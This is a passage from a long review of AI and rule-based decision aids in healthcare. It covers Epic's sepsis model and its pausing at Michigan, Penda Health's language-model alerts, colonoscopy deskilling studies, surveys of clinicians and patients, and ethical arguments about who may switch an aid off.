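Machine-learning systems can use more information about the patient than systems that check a list of drug pairs. One of them, MedAware, looks for prescriptions that seem wrong for the patient. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions.

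The last figure could be either total changes or changes per alert. If it is per alert, then with a hundredth as many alerts, total changes would have fallen to about a twelfth of their earlier number instead of rising eightfold. That could still be an improvement if many of the earlier changes were unnecessary.

MedAware also detects different problems from the older systems. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts. According to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, studies of the product ran it alongside the regular system. A hospital that keeps both systems fully switched on gets more alerts in total.

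Other filters learn to predict which alerts people will override, so the software can hide them. This works badly if people override nearly everything. Staff overrode 98.9% of the 2023 allergy alerts for reactions that were not life-threatening and 98.5% of those for life-threatening reactions. A filter that hid every alert would match their behaviour almost perfectly, but it would also hide the alerts for life-threatening reactions.

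*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* instead looks for evidence that the patient has already tolerated the drug. This evidence is about the patient, not how carefully someone read an earlier alert. But Wright and colleagues point out that past tolerance doesn't guarantee future safety and that the record may not list every drug the patient has taken.

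## Hospital AI tools that were switched off, abandoned or kept

Hospitals left many drug-safety alerts on for years while staff overrode most of them. But institutions have paused, replaced or redesigned some newer tools that predict an illness or comment on a clinician's decisions. One of the best-documented cases is a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software.

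### How accurate the Epic sepsis model was

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It raised alerts about 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research.

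University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model had sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Epic's figures were higher largely because it had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to recognise patients clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when limited to data from before patients were tested or treated.

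Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model identified sepsis that a clinician had missed in only 7% of patients with the condition, or about 180 people. For each of them, the model raised false alarms about roughly 34 others. Epic disputed the study. A hospital relying on Epic's own figures would have expected far fewer false alarms for each missed case the model caught.

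### The alerts that Michigan paused

Michigan stopped the alerts because there were too many of them, not because they were inaccurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

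The share of patients who set off alerts rose from 9% to 21% partly because hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise needs another explanation, such as sicker patients or COVID-19 symptoms that the model misclassified as sepsis. Researchers call the second possibility dataset shift, meaning that a model performs worse because its patients no longer resemble those in its training data.

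Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been a burden when staff were short, and many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

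The nurses reported the surge of alerts within weeks, but only the validation, published in 2021, revealed the model's many misses. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in a medical journal, points out that hospitals generally rely on clinicians to notice and report such problems. Relying on clinicians worked at Michigan because the problem was a surge of alerts rather than a rise in misses.

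### The model's return and its second version

Michigan later turned the alerts back on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Michigan and three other health systems used the original model for alerts until they replaced it with a second version, which Epic had released in 2022. Before switching, each health system tuned the new version on its own patients' records. Michigan switched in November 2024.

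In 227,091 hospital visits, the second version scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

That is a clear improvement, but staff who judge the model by how often its alerts are right could reasonably think that nothing has changed. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged at that threshold would have sepsis. The share was about the same in the 2018–2019 validation of the original model, which used a threshold that caught far fewer cases.

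The 60% is also a favorable estimate because it leaves out the 30% of Michigan patients with sepsis who met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model can't score patients reliably that early. Counting them as misses would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%.

Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original gave results from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A hospital with a result near the upper end could sensibly keep the original, but it would need to have tested the model to know that.

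### Penda Health: from advice on request to automatic alerts

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had an AI tool that seemed to give good advice, but clinicians often didn't use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda changed the tool. In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get a language model's comments on the visit so far. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses better than neutral and found none harmful. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

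In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks, so clinicians no longer chose when to get advice. When a clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

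Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to receive the alerts from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the rest, the software recorded the colours without showing them. Penda could therefore compare how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called "left in red", when clinicians saw the alerts and when they did not.

At first the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, although Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally good. Penda then relaxed the rules for red alerts about missing details of a patient's history and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Respected colleagues coached clinicians every week. Managers showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers', and many clinicians were surprised by the comparison. The rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts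 and stayed at 40% in the other. Because the software changes and the coaching came so close together, no one can tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Clinicians with alerts also began to trigger them less often. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without alerts. Those with alerts may have learned to practise better, or learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red result.

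Korom and colleagues tracked how individual clinicians varied, as well as the average, which few studies of such tools do. Among the clinicians most responsive to the alerts, at the tenth percentile, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. Among the least responsive, at the ninetieth percentile, it rose again near the end of the coaching period. The researchers suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged. They may also have seen more bad alerts than their colleagues, but the study doesn't report what clinicians did after a wrong alert, so it can't show whether a visible error made anyone ignore the next alert.

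Coaching all clinicians towards a left-in-red rate of zero could teach some of them to give up correct decisions. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found an error in 46% of the diagnoses left in red, compared with 21% of those left in green. By their judgement, more than half of the diagnoses that clinicians kept after a red alert contained no serious error.

Care still seems to have improved. During the coaching period, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. In the first month, the differences were 6% and 4%, and both could be due to chance. The physicians judged only written records, so some of the gain may reflect better note-taking. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the group without alerts said they were not feeling better, a difference that could also be due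 to chance. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Why tools fall out of use

Michigan's nurses and Penda's clinicians had different reasons for not wanting advice. The nurses were reacting to a visible failure, or what looked like one. At Penda, much of the trouble was that the tool didn't fit the way clinicians worked. In early tests of the automatic version, the check ran only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so even an accurate alert could come too late to change anything. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns of the same danger with sepsis alerts that reach the wrong person or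 come at the wrong time.

Institutions also end tools for reasons that have little to do with user control or visible errors. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), in the trade journal Becker's, reports that US health systems dropped tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026), also in Becker's, reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry, a database of cancer cases, after accuracy stalled near 80%. That accuracy can be almost useless for such a task, because if nobody knows which fifth of the entries is wrong, someone has to check them all.

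Records tend to make these causes hard to tell apart because they date the institution's decision, not the problems that led to it. A tool listed as "discontinued in October" may have lost the staff's trust, interrupted them at the wrong moment, or been well liked but too expensive. Usage logs from before the decision can help separate these causes. A sharp fall in use after a known error suggests lost trust, while low use from the first week suggests poor fit or poor training. The cause matters to anyone hoping to revive a tool. For example, a more accurate model would not have helped the Penda clinicians who wrote their notes too late.

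A serious failure doesn't always end a tool's use. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which several sites deployed even though it gave unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere want the off switch for an AI tool designed before the tool launches. The switch lets a hospital stop a bad tool quickly, but staff must then do the work without it.

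### Whether doctors lose skill while they use an aid

Doctors who have relied on an aid for months may do worse without it than before they had it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%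 of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less focused and less motivated without it.

But the patients also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

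With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain a lower rate with the AI switched on, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower the rate both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

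The fall also did not extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

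*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of switching AI off. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table compares the two studies, but only changes along a row are meaningful, because the Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for growths of at least 5 millimetres.

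| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, inexperienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did detectably worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish one, where the figure was 0.70, is therefore unlikely, but a smaller loss is possible. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because they were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

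A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline. One hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. In the rooms without AI, detection held steady overall, and the doctors who had been best at the start improved. Together, these results make the Polish finding look more like a possible risk than an established effect, at least for experienced doctors over a few months or years.

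If the effect is real, our pharmacist's record from before she had the aid would be the wrong figure to use when deciding whether she can do without it. Suppose she caught 90% of misfilled bottles before she had the aid, then lost about a fifth of her detection rate, as the Polish doctors appeared to. Without the aid, she would now catch 71% and miss almost three times as many misfills as she used to. Nobody has measured whether checking pills with an aid has any such effect, though, and the comparison with colonoscopy is loose.

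van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the Polish study, argue that some loss of skill is harmless if doctors spend the attention they save on other parts of the examination. It becomes unsafe when the AI fails or misleads and nobody can do the job without it. They propose that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, and audit performance with and without it separately. Besides keeping staff in practice, such sessions would show a hospital how well they currently do on their own.

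## What clinicians, pharmacists and patients say about control

Hospital records show what staff did with a tool but rarely what they wanted from it. Researchers ask them directly in surveys and interviews, although many respondents were talking about tools they had never used.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviews with 11. Among survey respondents, 75% said they would somewhat or strongly trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward. That fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient with no clear diagnosis.

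The same staff answered all four questions at one time, so the drop in trust is a difference between kinds of patient, not a change as staff gained experience. The answers also don't show that staff expected AI to be less accurate for sicker patients. They may have expected the same accuracy but worried more about the errors.

Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual approach in which hospitals begin with AI for less severely ill patients and extend it as trust grows. But five of the clinicians they interviewed also worked through a case of septic shock. These five were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people can't settle the question, but their answers suggest that starting with simpler cases may not be the best way to build trust.

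### Accept, reject or cancel

In the interviews, Darla and colleagues showed staff pairs of mock alerts based on a real one from a trial at Emory. The real alert advises clinicians to replace saline with a different fluid for certain patients with infections. In one version, the clinician pressed "accept" or "reject". In the other, the software had already changed the order, and a clinician who disagreed had to cancel the change. Ten of the 11 staff preferred the first version, which the researchers call "opt-in".

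Staff were choosing between software that recommends an action and software that acts unless someone stops it, and the second kind barely counts as a decision aid. Neither version required the clinician to ask first, so the result doesn't cover advice that appears only on request.

The two versions also differed in wording, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so the buttons may not explain the whole preference. Even if the 11 participants were a random sample of staff, the true share preferring the buttons could be from about 62% to 98%. Six participants were nurses, whom the researchers left out of the septic shock case because such decisions may fall outside a nurse's role. Several of the researchers also worked on the trial that the alert came from.

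Eight of the 11 preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. One nurse said that seeing "recommended by AI" on everything could damage trust. Yet all 57 people in the survey had rated transparency as important or very important. Darla and colleagues recognise the conflict and want more research before anyone designs alerts this way.

*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes the real alert, which offered the alternatives when a clinician ordered saline. Clinicians could keep the saline but had to give a reason. The alert appeared 1,378 times, and clinicians cancelled or dismissed it 26.3% of the time, far less often than doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. At most 74% of the alerts changed an order, since that figure may include cases where the clinician kept the saline and gave a reason. Still, staff seem to have tolerated the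 interruption as long as they made the final choice.

### Being able to say no

For *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems*, Ford, Edelman and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 general practitioners (GPs) in London and the south of England. The GPs wanted to be able to dismiss a tool, or leave parts of a form blank, when it didn't suit the patient. One complained of software that put a sepsis code in the patient's notes even after the doctor had marked the warning as inappropriate. Another couldn't close a warning without saying what action they had taken, such as calling an ambulance, and worried that the truthful answer would make them look like a bad doctor.

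The GPs also described dismissing alerts out of habit. One prescribed an antibiotic to a patient with a recorded allergy to it and found out only when the pharmacist rang. By contrast, one GP said colleagues paid careful attention to a reminder they had asked for, about whooping cough vaccination in pregnancy. Ford and colleagues add that many tools arrived without training, so GPs learned only how to disable them. Doctors who turn off a tool for that reason haven't judged its advice, so a short demonstration might help more than a better algorithm.

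Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed people who receive alerts and people who manage them at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Some of the 15 clinicians wanted to postpone alerts, turn them off, or see only those they had chosen as useful. But clinicians also accepted that an alert about a serious danger should be hard to ignore and would sometimes be wrong.

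The seven people on the management side had other worries. One committee member said colleagues favoured interruptive alerts because they feared someone would miss something, and added that "we don't trust" clinicians to do the right thing. An information systems staff member thought an alert was doing really well if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time, though a clinician who dismisses it the other 80% of the time may well disagree. Both views are reasonable, since clinicians are the ones interrupted and managers have to answer for a missed danger.

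Doctors may also want to decide whether to use a tool at all. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, asked 30 doctors at a hospital in Vellore, India, and 15 in Singapore about a proposed AI tool that would recommend antibiotics. Doctors in both places expected compulsory use to cause pushback, and some feared it would slow their work or make people rely on the tool too much. The Indian doctors said they would be more likely to adopt the tool if they could explore it freely first. One suggested a trial of three to six months, after which the hospital could make the tool partly mandatory. Some doctors thought a hospital that required the tool should take responsibility for what it recommends.

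The doctors in Singapore, who already used a simpler antibiotic aid, were more positive about the tool than those in India. Unlike some of the Boston clinicians, the Singapore doctors saw no need to customise it. People who want to be free to refuse a tool may not want to adjust its settings.

### What pharmacists wanted from a pill checker

In focus groups run by Zheng and colleagues, a pharmacist spoke of deactivating a pill checker after an error. The remark came in the first round, before the researchers presented a prototype, when nobody in the group had seen such a tool. It shows how the pharmacist expected to react to an imagined aid, with no record of correct answers to weigh against the error.

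In the same round, someone proposed almost the opposite, an aid that would not let a bottle through unless the photograph matched, though they admitted that this could cause problems. Pharmacists could not override even a single red cross from such an aid. Pharmacists in the same small group can therefore express both a wish for control and a wish for a strong safeguard.

Most of the pharmacists' requests were for ways to judge the advice rather than avoid it. They wanted to see which features the software had checked, its confidence level and, if the bottle held the wrong drug, what that drug was. They liked having an "unsure" option beside "accept" and "reject". They worried about judging pills from an overhead photograph and wanted to handle the pills themselves.

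They suggested testing the system with deliberate errors to build trust. If staff put the wrong pills in some test bottles, pharmacists could see how often the aid catches or misses a misfill, which they rarely learn from ordinary work. That would give them a better basis for deciding whether to keep the aid on than the false alarms they happen to remember.

### When people prefer a less effective design

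Darla and colleagues use the term "preference-effectiveness paradox" for the possibility that the alerts clinicians prefer are not the ones that work best. Clinicians may like an optional alert partly because it is easy to ignore. The Emory interviews can't show whether this happens, because nobody used the mock alerts in patient care.

A feature that users request can also have mixed effects. The Michigan researchers built their histogram because pharmacists in the focus groups had asked to see the software's confidence. The histogram lowered trust after correct rejections, but fewer misfilled bottles got through.

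In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a less intrusive alert can reduce use. In neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a statistical model flagged patients who might be at risk of attempting suicide. In a random half of 596 flagged visits, a window interrupted the clinician and suggested assessing the patient's risk. In the other half, a short note appeared in the patient summary, and the clinician had to move the cursor over it to open the same window.

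| | Interrupting window | Note in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Visits** | 289 | 307 |
| **Clinician chose to assess the patient** | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| **Clinician documented an assessment** | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Of the 12 clinicians who responded to the quiet note, 11 documented an assessment. Only 63 of the 121 who agreed in the interrupting window did so, which suggests that some clicked "yes" mainly to get back to work. Even so, the window led to about six times as many documented assessments per visit as the note did. The year before, when neither version was in place, clinicians at the same clinics documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so there is no sign that the quiet note helped.

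It is unclear whether the extra assessments helped patients. The model's average predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was a little over 3%, or about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found no recorded attempts in either group. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and assessments may have prevented a few, but the model probably overstated the risk. If so, clinicians who ignored the quiet note may have done little harm, and the alert may have prompted assessments that weren't worth clinicians' time.

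Clinicians don't always prefer the quieter version, and Walsh and colleagues did not test which one they preferred. In *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, a survey of Dutch GPs, respondents chose only interruptive support, such as a pop-up, in 54% of answers, only quieter support, such as an item on a task list, in 35%, and both in the rest. The share choosing only interruptive support ranged from 7% for one clinical rule to 75% for another. A hospital would therefore learn more by asking staff about particular alerts than by asking whether they like interruptions in general.

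### Withdrawing a tool that may cause harm

In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) came close to asking directly about switching an aid off in a UK pilot survey of 42 people, mainly patients and health professionals. One proposed rule was that AI systems "will be taken out of service" if people suspect that using them creates a risk of harm that nobody can reduce.

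Many respondents thought this was too obvious to explain, and one wrote that suspicion alone should be enough. Another pointed out that every drug can cause harm, and that holding AI to a stricter standard could mean shutting down systems with many benefits.

This rule is about withdrawing a dangerous system from service. Strong support for it doesn't mean that people want an individual user to be able to switch off an aid after any visible error. A pharmacist annoyed by a false alarm would seldom have grounds to invoke the rule, but if the aid missed an error and the wrong drug went out, that might justify at least an investigation.

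### Patients who want to opt out

Patients who opt out of AI remove it from their own care, whichever clinician they see, while clinicians who switch off an aid remove it for all their patients, including those who would have wanted it.

Richardson, Smith and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 US patients for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021). Participants felt patients should be able to choose whether clinicians use AI in their care, and to dispute its recommendations. None of them knew of a time when AI had affected their care.

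In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of patient advisory councils in a US hospital network to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that patients should be able to opt out averaged 3.33, close to neutral, while the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care averaged 4.48. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 patients (66.7%) said it was important or very important to be involved in deciding whether AI is used in their care. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want a say in that decision without insisting on a veto.

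People may also want the right to refuse AI even if they don't intend to exercise that right. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of 20 people in the UK, most of them from minority or marginalised groups. One wanted to be able "to opt in or opt out at any time", but the prevailing attitude was hopeful. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries, of whom 57.6% viewed AI in healthcare positively and 71.4% preferred facilities that use it.

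An opt-out also needs a workable alternative. One of Smith and Ives's respondents asked, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" If a patient refused the pill checker, a pharmacist could still check the bottle by eye. A hospital whose staff no longer read certain scans without AI might have nothing comparable to offer.

Patients also care about how much control their doctors have. Richardson's participants expected doctors to protect them from the AI's mistakes, and Stein and colleagues' interviewees wanted the doctor to make the final decision. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, a 71-year-old man wondered whether doctors would feel pressure to conform to the algorithm. These views support letting clinicians reject advice, but they give much less support to letting a clinician switch off a safety check for everyone.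 A patient could reasonably want the pharmacist to be able to reject advice but not to switch off the check.

### How far to rely on the answers

People who agree to be interviewed about alerts may have unusually strong feelings about them. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians and got four volunteers, then recruited 11 more whom colleagues had suggested. Counting opinions in such a group is a poor way to estimate how common they are across the hospital.

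One interview can be enough to uncover a fault. If a doctor reports that software added a sepsis code after they had rejected the warning, the hospital can check and correct that without knowing how many doctors object. The fault might never show up in a log of overrides.

Interviews are less reliable for predicting whether people will keep using an aid after it makes an error. A pharmacy could test such predictions by asking staff, before installing a pill checker, what would make them switch it off. It could then compare their answers with what they do after their first false alarm and first known miss.

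## Arguments, rules and practice on who may switch an aid off

Clinicians who want control over a decision aid often appeal to professional autonomy, the freedom to decide how to treat each patient. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that doctors need this freedom because general rules don't fit every patient, and that they may use it only to serve the patient's health and wishes. Patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because the life is their own, but doctors have no such right to be arbitrary. It is therefore legitimate to limit a doctor's freedom if something else serves the patient better.

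Funer and Wiesing conclude that a doctor has no right to ignore an aid when evidence shows that using it leads to better decisions for patients. But she may, and sometimes must, reject any single recommendation if she has arguments that it isn't best for this patient. Their reasoning is about doctors, but it seems to apply to pharmacists too, because a pharmacist's power to release or withhold a bottle also exists for the patient's sake.

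Whether people have a duty to use an aid depends on how well they decide with it, not on how accurate the aid is alone. For the pill checker, the first Michigan trial supports a duty, because pharmacists passed fewer misfilled bottles with the plain aid than without it. But the task was simulated, and a pharmacy with a different aid or camera can't assume the same benefit.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reach a similar position with a different argument. They argue that only a person can take moral responsibility for a patient, so clinicians must have what they call meaningful human control over AI. If a tool is known to be accurate, clinicians have a duty to consult it but no duty to defer to it. Institutions decide which tools are available, and clinicians decide which to use for each patient. A radiologist could therefore set aside an image-analysis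 tool in a particular case, but would need a reason if the tool reduces errors, because Omeljančiuk and colleagues regard declining to use such a tool without justification as a professional failure.

The two papers disagree about what should happen when a clinician's freedom conflicts with an institution's demands. Funer and Wiesing would settle the conflict according to the patient's best interest. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that the demand must give way if it prevents the clinician from acting as a moral agent towards the patient. Suppose a compulsory pill check halved the number of misfilled bottles that reached patients but left pharmacists feeling like machine operators. Funer and Wiesing's test would support keeping the check compulsory, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues' test might not. For a safety check, the patient's interest seems the better test, because the patient is the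 one who takes the wrong tablets.

### The case for a user's switch

The most common argument for letting users switch an aid off is about responsibility. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to hold clinicians accountable for the results of a recommendation they could not decline. They also point out that clinicians answer for systems designed by a company and installed by a hospital, without being able to verify how those systems work.

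This is a good argument for letting a pharmacist override a red cross. It doesn't show that she must be able to remove the cross from her screen, since she can refuse advice she has seen. The best reply is that advice can influence people who mean to judge for themselves. The veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's flags before making their own assessment agreed with them more often, whether the flags were right or wrong. Someone who has to answer for her judgement may reasonably want to form it before seeing the advice. But software can allow that by hiding the advice until she has decided, which keeps the check in place.

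Fear of blame can also undermine the power to refuse. Funer and Wiesing warn that without solid legal safeguards, an aid's recommendations may become "quasi-commands", because doctors will fear the legal consequences of departing from them. They add that someone who disagrees with an AI often has to produce far more and better evidence than the AI's recommendation was based on. If a pharmacist overrides a red cross and the patient comes to harm, the log will contain the warning. Switching the aid off would keep such a warning out of the log, but it would also remove the patient's protection, so it is a poor substitute for legal protection of reasonable overrides.

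Users are also often the first to notice when an aid goes wrong in their own workplace, as the Michigan nurses were with the flood of sepsis alerts. A pharmacist whose camera has slipped may need to act within minutes, and a committee that meets once a month would be too slow. However, the errors she notices are mostly false alarms, so she may turn off an aid that is irritating but useful and leave on one that approves everything. If she turns off only her own screen and tells nobody, a colleague who uses the same camera in the afternoon has to find the fault again. Users' local knowledge is therefore a reason to give them a quick way to stop the aid, provided that stopping it also reports the problem.

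Supporters of an off switch can also argue that people who can't turn an aid off will find ways around it. Staff who dismiss drug-safety alerts unread have in effect muted them, which gives this argument some support.

Some people act on advice they would rather not have received. In the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial, a window that interrupted clinicians led to far more documented assessments than a note that didn't interrupt them. Workarounds are a reason to find out what is wrong with an aid, but they don't prove that its users would be better off without it.

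### The case against a user's switch

Opponents of letting users switch off an aid worry that people will abandon a good one after one bad error. The evidence for this is weaker than commonly believed. In the diagram experiment, people reacted less to extra errors than the counting method predicts, and nobody has measured how often pharmacists turn off an aid after a false alarm.

The stronger worry is that people who switch an aid off may not switch it back on, like the operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant. Suppose that each day a pharmacist has a 1 in 100 chance of switching off a working aid, and a 1 in 500 chance of switching it back on once it is off. In the long run, the aid will be off on five days out of six, even though she rarely overreacts, because each overreaction lasts 500 days on average.

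When an aid is off, patients lose a protection they may not know they had. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to tell patients when they use AI and what it is for. If patients should know that, it seems at least as important to tell them when a check the pharmacy normally runs is off. But Omeljančiuk and colleagues don't think patients' right to consent lets them limit which tools a clinician uses. On that view, patients can't insist that the aid be off, and presumably can't insist that it be on either.

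A defender of the switch can reply that patients depend on many things they never hear about, such as how tired the pharmacist is, and that a bad aid can also harm them without their knowledge. This is true, but a pharmacy can decide who controls the aid, even though it can't eliminate tiredness.

If each pharmacist can switch the aid off, a patient's care also depends on who is on shift, which the patient doesn't choose. Going by the rates in the Michigan trial, a pharmacist working with the aid off would be about twice as likely to miss a misfilled bottle as one who leaves it on.

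Requiring everyone to leave the aid on would not make care equal, though. At Penda Health, clinicians who saw alerts from the same software differed widely in how many they resolved. Some differences in use are also justified. Funer and Wiesing note that training data will never be equally good for everyone, and ask whether more harm to one group is acceptable if a larger group benefits greatly. An aid that works well on average may do badly for one hospital's patients or one kind of tablet, and requiring everyone to use it for everything would spread that harm evenly rather than prevent it.

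### Rejecting advice while the aid stays on

The simplest compromise is to let users reject any single recommendation but leave the aid running. This matches Funer and Wiesing's division almost exactly and limits the damage from a bad decision to one patient.

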